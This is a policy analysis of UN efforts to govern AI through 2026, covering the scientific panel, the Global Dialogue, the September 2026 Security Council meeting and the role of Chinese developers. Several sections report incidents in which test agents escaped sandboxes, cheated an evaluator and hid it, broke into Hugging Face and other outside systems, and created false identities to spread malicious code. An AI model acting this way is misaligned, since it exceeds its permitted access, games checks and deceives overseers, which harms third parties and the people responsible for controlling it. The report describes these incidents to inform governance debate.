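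The Assembly adopted the resolution on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries and China, said the group's "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for giving up on capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union welcomed the panel's scientific independence. The United States did not block the consensus, but within a month it told the Security Council that it rejected "centralized control" of AI.

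Under the resolution, the Secretary-General recommends 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality. The panel's main task is to write a yearly report synthesising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It can add shorter briefs on urgent subjects. It updates the Assembly up to twice a year and hears governments' views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

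The panel cannot make rules, inspect a company or demand its data. Its nearest model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, has the same limits, but governments review that panel's drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. Each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel needs nobody's approval, so it can publish within months, which suits a fast-changing field, but the US or Chinese government can more easily dismiss a finding it never had to accept.

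### The members and the vote against them

Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Guterres proposed his list of 40 members for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The panel's *Panel Members* gives their backgrounds. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who addressed the Security Council in 2025, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Both American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, work at universities.

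The scientific panel's Chinese members are Song Haitao, who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Wang is the closest connection to one of the four main Chinese developers, but he has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since July 2023. Nobody on the panel is listed as working for DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba.

American companies are better represented, with four members working for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The panel lists these members under Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so none counts as American. A limit on nationality therefore does little to balance the influence of companies that recruit worldwide. Members serve in a personal capacity, but Oweke doubts whether the panel can avoid industry pressure when four of its experts have their main jobs at such firms.

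The General Assembly usually makes appointments like these without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Another 72 states did not take part.

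The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the *Inquirer*, a Philippine newspaper, she also said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. Her objection to ceding authority is hard to reconcile with the resolution, which does not even let the panel recommend policies. Her complaint about transparency is stronger, because Britain, which voted in favour, also asked the panel's members to agree on how they would handle evidence and disagreements, and to publish the procedures.

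Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a manager at the state-owned bank Sberbank. China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### What the panel has published

The scientific panel's members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Their central warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's capabilities. They also said that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

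According to Tanner and colleagues, the scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining tenth or so, which partly explains why so many governments care about capacity. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

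#### The brief on AI agents

The panel's first thematic brief came out on 21 September 2026, two days before Bengio spoke at the Security Council's fourth meeting on AI. It is a study of an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, including many from Chinese developers.

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated a system that was evaluating them and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

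Bengio saw this as combining the three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but it said that stopping these agents gives no assurance about more capable ones.

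Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject most of this framing. (Virginia Dignum had advised Guterres on AI.) They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They say the panel shifted blame from the company to the model and gave too little attention to legal liability, which already exists and does not depend on disputed claims about catastrophe. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of a mind with motives.

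The last objection is a reasonable warning about interpreting the agents' messages, but the agents broke into computer systems whatever those messages meant. The two accounts of the cause are also more compatible than the article's title suggests, because a company can be at fault for poor security and still have trained a system that behaves in ways it did not want. Liability would give OpenAI a reason to be more careful, but engineers would still have to find out which training methods produce such behaviour.

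The panel had no power to investigate the incident, so it relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the testing organisation METR, and earlier research. If another developer, Chinese or American, kept a similar breach secret, the panel might have nothing to study. The panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Security Council's responsibility, although the panel's own mandate covers only civilian AI.

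### The first Global Dialogue

The UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in September 2025. The US government stayed away from the launch, but Microsoft and Meta took part. CSIS reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing gaps in capacity, while Meta encouraged other countries to follow the Trump administration's AI plan.

The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service, gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more states attended than at any AI safety summit. The panel presented its preliminary report, and governments and other participants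 then discussed AI's effects, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight.

The United States attended at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. Guterres wanted a global system to govern AI. He also proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

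The accounts by CADE and by Tanner and colleagues mention no speaker from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai. More than 1,000 organisations took part, so a Chinese developer could well have attended or spoken in a smaller session without attracting notice. But Chinese developers were less visible than American ones in Geneva that week. The ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, which first met there on 8 July, brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues name no executive from a Chinese company. The main Chinese contribution on AI testing that they report came from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

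The session's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary that recorded calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries, for protection of children and human rights, and for closer international cooperation. A chairs' summary doesn't need every government's consent, so it can be franker than a negotiated declaration, but it doesn't commit governments to anything. The second session is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not yet provided for a third, while the panel's members have a mandate until February 2029.

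### Why more speeches have not meant more agreement

In September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, five delegations mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly's annual debate. In September 2026 it came up in 128 of 194 speeches, or about two-thirds, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The count shows how quickly AI became a normal subject for presidents and foreign ministers. It is weak evidence of what they want done, since speeches for and against global governance of AI count equally. A minister can also mention AI to ask for data centres, warn about autonomous weapons or advertise a national strategy.

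The consultations before the Geneva session drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first. The two goals can support each other, because a country with its own experts and computers is better able to test the models it uses. But they compete for money and negotiating time, and they conflict directly over the release of open-weight models.

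Experts at the July discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the Assembly's September session would achieve anything substantial unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when somebody misuses an open-weight model. Such a response would require the model's developer, quite possibly a Chinese company, to share what it knows with foreign governments. The Assembly has not asked developers to do this in any text it has adopted.

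## The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for the week when world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The Council held the meeting, its 10,228th, on 23 September. Yoshua Bengio spoke first, followed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Reuters had reported the day before that DeepSeek was also expected to speak, but press accounts of the meeting mention no speaker from a Chinese company.

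This was the Council's fourth formal meeting on AI, although some reports gave a lower number. Zhang (2026) counted it as the second, after the 2023 debate, in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. But Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists the American meeting of December 2024 as the second, and South Korea's debate of September 2025 was the third. The meetings are easy to miscount because they share a general agenda item with many other subjects.

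Security Council Report, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, called the French meeting the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It was also the first at which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke, though Anthropic had sent another of its co-founders in 2023.

### The incidents that prompted it

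France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said he called the meeting because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, after both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He gave this explanation a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an essay in the French review *Le Grand Continent*.

The first was the intrusion into Hugging Face that the UN's scientific panel examined in its brief on AI agents. OpenAI was testing agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep software off the internet and other people's computers. Between 9 and 13 July, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face. According to Barrot, they were looking for the answers to the exercise OpenAI had given them.

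According to Hugging Face's timeline, which Stanciuc cites, the agents took about 17,600 actions over the five days, an average of one every 25 seconds. A human security team could hardly have examined each action as it happened.

OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models that it had meant to have no internet access reached real outside systems during similar tests. Barrot describes versions of Claude entering a company's infrastructure without permission and creating false identities in an attempt to distribute malicious code.

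Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. Another came to light on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, about three months earlier (Reuters, *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful*, 2026). The Center on International Cooperation identifies the target as a database of health statistics.

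### The weeks before the meeting

Council members had already discussed AI privately on 2 September, in an informal interactive dialogue with a practical focus, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. This was an unusual use of the closed format and suggests that some members wanted more than another round of speeches.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked AI companies that month to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed it as fearmongering. ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) said Amodei and Altman had both called for a slower pace.

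Governments were divided too. Secretary-General António Guterres told world leaders they could not ignore the dangers of rapidly advancing AI, while President Donald Trump said existing safeguards were enough.

On 14 September a French diplomatic source told reporters that a Council meeting on AI was likely the following week, as Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported. France thus made its plans public only nine days before the meeting. Later that week, OpenAI announced that Altman would attend.

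#### France's case for involving the Council

In its concept note, France emphasised the dangers of malicious use of AI and loss of control over advanced models. It also argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

This was a stronger answer than Britain had given in 2023 to Russia's objection that AI was not a matter for the Council. The Council has long dealt with biological and chemical weapons, and in Resolution 1540 of 2004 it required every state to adopt laws prohibiting non-state groups from making or acquiring them. If an AI model gives such a group the expertise it lacks, the problem falls within a subject on which the Council has already imposed duties.

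Loss of control is harder to fit within the Council's mandate, because there may be no hostile state or armed group behind it. But the Council does not always require one. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. An escaped AI agent that damaged systems in several countries could qualify on similar grounds, if enough members agreed and no permanent member used its veto. The agents at Hugging Face did far less harm than Ebola, so this argument depends on what more capable agents might do.

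### The invitation to Chinese developers

Relations between American and Chinese developers were poor when the French were drawing up their list of speakers. On 8 September, American agencies had issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai of distillation, which means sending a model a very large number of requests and using the answers to train another model. Companies routinely distill their own models to produce smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which can save a good deal of research and may copy the model's skills without its safeguards.

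A DeepSeek executive at the Council would have spoken alongside the head of OpenAI, which in January 2025 had similarly accused DeepSeek of copying.

The meeting also came at a delicate time for the Chinese and US governments. Xi Jinping travelled to Washington for a state visit that day, and officials from both countries had been discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents.

#### What Reuters reported beforehand

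On 22 September, Reuters reported that DeepSeek was expected to speak to the Council alongside American companies, citing two people familiar with the plans (Stanciuc 2026, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week*). One of them said that several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had been invited. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was not expected to attend. One source warned that the plans could change at the last minute. DeepSeek and Moonshot had not answered Reuters' requests for comment.

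That same day, a French official listed the people who would brief the Council at the start of the session. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives four names in speaking order: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Amodei and Delangue would speak by video link. No Chinese company was on the list.

The two reports don't necessarily contradict each other. Reuters' source was talking about invitations, which a company can receive without speaking, and the French official was talking about the final programme. But the report that DeepSeek would speak was wrong, or at least out of date by the next day.

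Chinese media continued to report the invitations on 23 September. Red Star News (2026) reported in its headline, *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席*, that Chinese and American AI giants would attend the meeting by invitation. Zhang's *Global Times* article, published that evening in Beijing (about 9 a.m. in New York), still said that DeepSeek and Moonshot were expected to brief the Council. Chinese experts in the article welcomed this as a sign of Chinese companies' growing role in discussions of AI. Editors at the *Global Times*, at least, then, saw nothing awkward about a Chinese company appearing before the Council.

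#### Who actually spoke

Two reports published after the meeting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua name the same four invited speakers as the French list. They are Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), in Chinese, and *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), in English. Neither mentions DeepSeek or Moonshot. Xinhua would probably have reported a speech by a Chinese company, so the omission is fairly good evidence that there was none. It is weaker evidence about attendance, since a company employee could have watched from the public gallery without any reporter noticing.

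Nobody appears to have published a reason for the absence, so it is unclear whether the companies declined, the French changed their list, or Reuters' source was mistaken about the invitations. The press accounts do not mention a procedural vote on any speaker, so members probably settled any disagreement before the meeting. No published account connects the absence to the distillation advisory or Xi's visit.

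Barrot writes that he decided to "summon" (*convoquer*) the American executives. The word is too strong, because the Council can invite a private person under rule 39 but the invitation does not oblige them to come. Altman, Amodei and Delangue all took part voluntarily, and a Chinese executive could also have refused.

### What the four speakers proposed

Bengio and the three executives all wanted companies to share more information about incidents, though they disagreed about much else. The table compares their proposals and draws mainly on Xinhua's English report.

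| Speaker | On incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, scientific panel | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Licensing of frontier AI, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities |
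| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, and common standards for testing |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Wider use of open-source AI |

#### Reporting incidents

The proposals differ in how much a company would have to disclose. Amodei's would cover the fewest cases, because someone would first have to decide that an incident was important for global security. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify, but a test agent's visit to a government statistics website is a less clear case. Without the common definition Bengio requested, two companies could have the same kind of incident and only one would report it.

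Delangue wanted much more, including full agent traces. A trace records each step an agent took, including its commands and the results it received. With full traces, outside researchers could work out how an attack began and which safeguards failed without relying on the developer's summary. But traces can contain passwords, customers' data and a usable method of attack. A workable rule would need to give investigators early access and require such details to be removed before wider publication.

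Altman's secure channels would connect governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Their more immediate purpose would be to warn potential victims about new threats and vulnerabilities. The UN's directory of contacts for cyber incidents already does a little of this between states, but AI companies would have to supply the information first.

#### Slowing down, licensing and testing

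Bengio criticised the companies most strongly. He told the Council that they had no convincing technical solutions to the catastrophic risks they admit their products pose. He said that AI agents had escaped containment that summer, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

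He also rejected the argument that competition forces companies to keep going. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. Companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he told the Council that they can. Any one company could indeed delay its next model, but a rival, perhaps a Chinese one, might use the delay to catch up. Licensing would address part of this problem, because every developer in a country would need official permission on the same terms. Developers elsewhere could still continue unless their own governments introduced similar rules.

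Altman said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe. How strict this principle is depends largely on who judges the evidence. If OpenAI judges its own, the principle resembles the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. Altman seemed to recognise the problem when he said that "labs in San Francisco alone" cannot make the most important decisions, and that accountable governments must shape them. In another version of the Reuters report, he added that rival countries have cooperated before when a powerful new technology gave them a shared interest.

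Altman also offered three broad principles: people should stay at the centre of decisions, economic and scientific gains should benefit people, and AI should help individuals realise their potential. Few governments would object to these principles, and none would need to change what it does to follow them.

Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China, Russia and the United States already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has prohibited the development of such weapons by any means since 1975. A new agreement would therefore add little to the existing restrictions on states themselves, but it could add something if it required states to make AI developers test for this danger and block it.

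His second proposal, ways to assess models and verify commitments, would be much harder to carry out. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001. Checking an AI model is in some ways easier than searching a country for a hidden laboratory, since an evaluator can test the model directly. But the developer must give the evaluator access to the right model, including unreleased versions. American and Chinese organisations have so far been reluctant to give each other that access.

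Amodei also wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. These would be good for safety if they were demanding enough, but they would also benefit Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, because both already employ large testing teams and smaller developers would find the same tests more expensive.

#### A Chinese model in the American companies' dispute

Delangue told the Council, "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI." The AI that Hugging Face used in its defence included a Chinese model, which the company chose, according to Reuters, because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools.

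The choice makes sense. A defender analysing an attack may have to show a model malicious code and ask how it works, but an attacker might ask the same thing, so a model with strict safeguards may refuse both. A model with weaker safeguards could help Hugging Face quickly, but it could also help a criminal. The example supports Delangue's view that defenders need access to capable models. It is much weaker evidence that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, because it doesn't account for attacks that the same model assisted elsewhere.

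Delangue used it to argue against keeping powerful systems "behind closed doors". He thinks the biggest danger is unequal access, where attackers may have better AI than the people they attack, and a handful of companies or countries may have far more of it than anyone else. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this argument because it is the main site where people share open models. As with Yann LeCun's speech in 2024, an American company made the case for open models that DeepSeek or Moonshot might have made.

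Delangue also disagreed with the tone of the meeting, warning that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Bengio had said that the agents' actions would be crimes if a human had committed them, and Barrot compared the current situation to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

### How governments responded

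According to Shang and Tan, Barrot told the Council that AI development must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. He argued that the world must regulate AI as it once regulated the atom, to get the benefits and avoid the worst.

The comparison with nuclear energy is sobering. The General Assembly created a commission on atomic energy in January 1946, within months of the first use of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not begin work until 1957, when both countries already had hydrogen bombs, and its role was much narrower than originally planned.

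Among the other permanent members, Britain took the position closest to France's. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the technology leaders were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, Associated Press). Miliband wanted governments to ensure that AI companies are transparent and to become better at preventing accidents. He promised that when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, it would put AI at the centre of discussions and seek a single set of global safety standards.

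Taking the subject to the G20 has some advantages. China, Russia and the United States are all members, and Britain will control the agenda for a whole year instead of a month. But the G20 cannot adopt binding rules, most countries are not members, and its declarations traditionally need consensus. The American objection would also remain.

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify new international bodies to restrict it. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits of its technology. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken much the same position a year earlier. The day before the meeting, Trump had said that the United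 States would reject efforts to control the technology while it competed with China.

Kratsios's wording allows talks that do not lead to an international authority, including the bilateral ones with China on incidents, but leaves very little room for licensing or common standards that bind American companies. The two most prominent American developers had therefore asked the Council for more international cooperation than their own government would accept.

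China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and cooperation and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Shang and Tan. He wanted AI to contribute to peace, stability and prosperity. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's support for shared global governance with the American rejection of international controls. The two positions do differ, but Fu's general principles would be much easier for China to accept than a specific duty, such as letting foreign experts verify what DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models can do.

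Alexander Lepkin, Russia's deputy ambassador, agreed that people must keep control over AI. But he said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that international dialogue should be inclusive, consensual and intergovernmental. The last condition is hard to reconcile with a meeting at which three chief executives were among the main speakers, and it would make companies, Chinese or American, less welcome in any process that followed.

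In practice, Russia and the United States both oppose giving an international body power over AI, and either could veto a resolution to do so. Russia wanted to protect state sovereignty, while Kratsios mainly wanted to protect the pace of American development.

The news agencies wrote mostly about the permanent members and the executives, and the Associated Press and Xinhua reports do not describe any speech by the ten elected members. Slovenia, which had asked for regular briefings on AI, and Guyana, which wanted to use AI to detect breaches of sanctions, had left the Council since the previous debate. Their terms ended at the end of 2025, before the Council had acted on either idea.

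### No text, and no agreed next step

The Council does not appear to have adopted anything. The Associated Press and Xinhua describe only speeches. They mention no vote, resolution or presidential statement, and no deadline or working group to take the proposals further.

A short statement on incident reporting might have been the easiest text to agree on, because all four outside speakers supported better reporting and the United States was already discussing notifications with China. It would still have needed the consent of all 15 members, and Russia would have had to accept a Council role it had questioned since 2023. The press reports do not mention a French draft.

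Barrot nonetheless described the meeting as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was "irreversible". It is hard to see why, since the presidency passed to another member a week later and the Council will return to the subject only if a future president or another member proposes it. France did secure more attention for AI than its predecessors had, helped by an unusually alarming summer and the presence of well-known executives. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank that works on preventing conflict, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but had not yet been excluded from them.

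## What the presence or absence of Chinese developers changes

The Council heard ten briefings from outside speakers at its four formal meetings on AI. Nine people gave them, because Yoshua Bengio spoke twice.

| Meeting | Briefer | Employer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jack Clark | Anthropic | United States |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
| December 2024 | Yann LeCun | Meta and New York University | United States |
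| December 2024 | Fei-Fei Li | Stanford University | United States |
| September 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal | Canada |
| September 2025 | Yejin Choi | Stanford University | United States |
| September 2026 | Yoshua Bengio, for the UN's scientific panel | Université de Montréal | Canada |
| September 2026 | Sam Altman | OpenAI | United States |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | United States |
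| September 2026 | Clément Delangue | Hugging Face | United States |

The last column gives the employer's country, so Delangue, who is French, appears under the United States. Company employees gave five of the ten briefings, and all five worked for American companies. Zeng is the only briefer from a Chinese institution.

The table leaves out UN officials and the informal Arria-formula meetings, which Security Council Report also counts separately. It also leaves out an open debate on 24 November 2026 because the subject was conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, although Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at length about AI there (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

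No company based outside the United States, Chinese or otherwise, has ever briefed these meetings, and neither has Google, one of the three strongest developers. This imbalance would matter only if a Chinese developer could add something that the Council lacks.

### What developers know

The most practical reason to invite developers is that they know things diplomats don't. In 2023 Clark told the UN Security Council that companies had an "information advantage" over governments, according to its official record. The break-in at Hugging Face three years later supports this, since the UN's scientific panel had to rely heavily on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose.

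For open-weight models, this advantage is smaller than it looks. Anyone can download such a model and test what it can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified the latest model from Z.ai as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and it did not need Z.ai's permission to do so. (The committee uses the company's former name, Zhipu.)

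Developers know much more than outsiders about what happened before a release, including how they trained the model, which tests went wrong and what they decided to remove. MiniMax, for example, described how its M4 model escaped from a test environment, which no foreign evaluator could have learned from the published weights.

After a release, however, the maker of an open-weight model may know less about how people use it than the maker of a closed one. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told congressional investigators it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Alibaba therefore probably can't see how Airbnb uses its copies, and it wouldn't see how a criminal used one either.

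In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the US House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source tool, developed in China for testing computer defences and powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have records that would help the police if an attacker in such a case uses its online service, but it may have none if the attacker runs a downloaded copy of the model.

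Investigators would want those records within hours or days, and a 15-minute speech in New York would not provide them. The information argument is therefore a good reason to include Chinese developers in an incident-reporting system, but a weaker reason to have one of them brief the Council. Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst whom Zhang interviewed on the day of the September meeting, made a similar proposal for shared services under the UN to report vulnerabilities and detect deepfakes, with technical help from both China and Western countries.

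### How widely people use Chinese models

The economist Liu Gang, another Chinese expert in the same article, said meaningful AI governance requires all the major technology companies to take part. His argument depends on how important Chinese models are outside China, and American lawmakers produced some of the best evidence on that in 2026.

House Republicans Andrew Garbarino, of the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, of the committee on China, published a report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

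One of Airbnb's customised Qwen models helps with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day, according to IANS. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation, and it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

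Price explains much of this. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University points to the low cost of Chinese models and how easily a company's engineers can adapt them. DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis.

House lawmakers wanted their report to discourage the use of Chinese models, and they looked closely at three companies already known to use them, so the figures don't show what share of American businesses do. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure among the report's 12 recommendations. Chinese industry experts had already called the lawmakers' request to DoorDash politically driven,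 according to *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (Global Times, 2026). But the usage figures came from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate them to lawmakers who disapproved. Spending figures would be a worse guide to usage because the models are free to download.

#### How far behind are they?

The two chairmen also write that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" American ones in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence is a September 2026 test by an American developer that the report's foreword does not name. The developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

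Five months is not very different from six, so this doesn't really show that the gap has closed, but it does show that a gap of that size gives less protection than people might think. The maker of Mythos Preview could decide who used it, but nobody can take back Z.ai's weights, and the report estimates that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Rules on dangerous capabilities that applied only to American companies might delay the spread of such a capability by less than half a year.

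This is a strong argument for rules that cover Chinese developers but a much weaker one for hearing from them at the Council, because a resolution could require China to regulate DeepSeek even if nobody from the company had ever spoken there.

Chinese developers could still help governments avoid writing rules that don't work for open-weight models. For example, Delangue proposed mandatory sharing of full agent traces. OpenAI can keep traces for agents on its own servers, but Alibaba can't hand over traces from an agent that runs on someone else's computers, so the user or the hosting company would have to share them. An engineer who releases open-weight models would probably notice this problem sooner than a diplomat would. But Delangue presumably understands it too, since Hugging Face hosts these models, so the Council doesn't strictly need a Chinese company to explain it.

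### Public promises and fear of rivals

If a promise is specific and public, others can check whether the company kept it. Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by a fixed date, so outsiders could later point out that it hadn't. Similarly, France's foreign minister could complain that OpenAI and Anthropic had serious accidents after promising better security. The promises didn't prevent these failures, but they made it harder for the companies to say that nobody had expected anything of them.

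Most speeches at the Council are too vague for critics to hold the speakers to them. Critics can quote Altman's call for strong evidence of safety when OpenAI releases its next model, but they will struggle to prove that the company broke its word, because he didn't specify what evidence would be enough. It would be even harder to show that a Chinese company had broken its word if its executive had only endorsed "safe and controllable" AI. A specific promise, such as reporting every escape from a test environment within 72 hours, would be much more useful, and a company could make it in a press release instead of at the Council.

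Chinese participation might also make American companies and their government more willing to accept limits. In August 2026 five Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about its "unpredictable approach" to frontier AI. They were partly reacting to a June export-control order that had forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. They warned that inconsistent policy would give customers a reason to move to foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. In September President Trump objected to controlling the technology on the grounds that the United States was competing with China.

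The fear of losing customers has some basis, but the senators may have overstated the role of regulation. Bresnick told Gioino that the prices American companies charge for their best models matter more, although he agreed that unpredictable rules make the problem worse. If he is right, many customers would choose Chinese models even without new American safety rules, and a moderate rule might not drive many more away.

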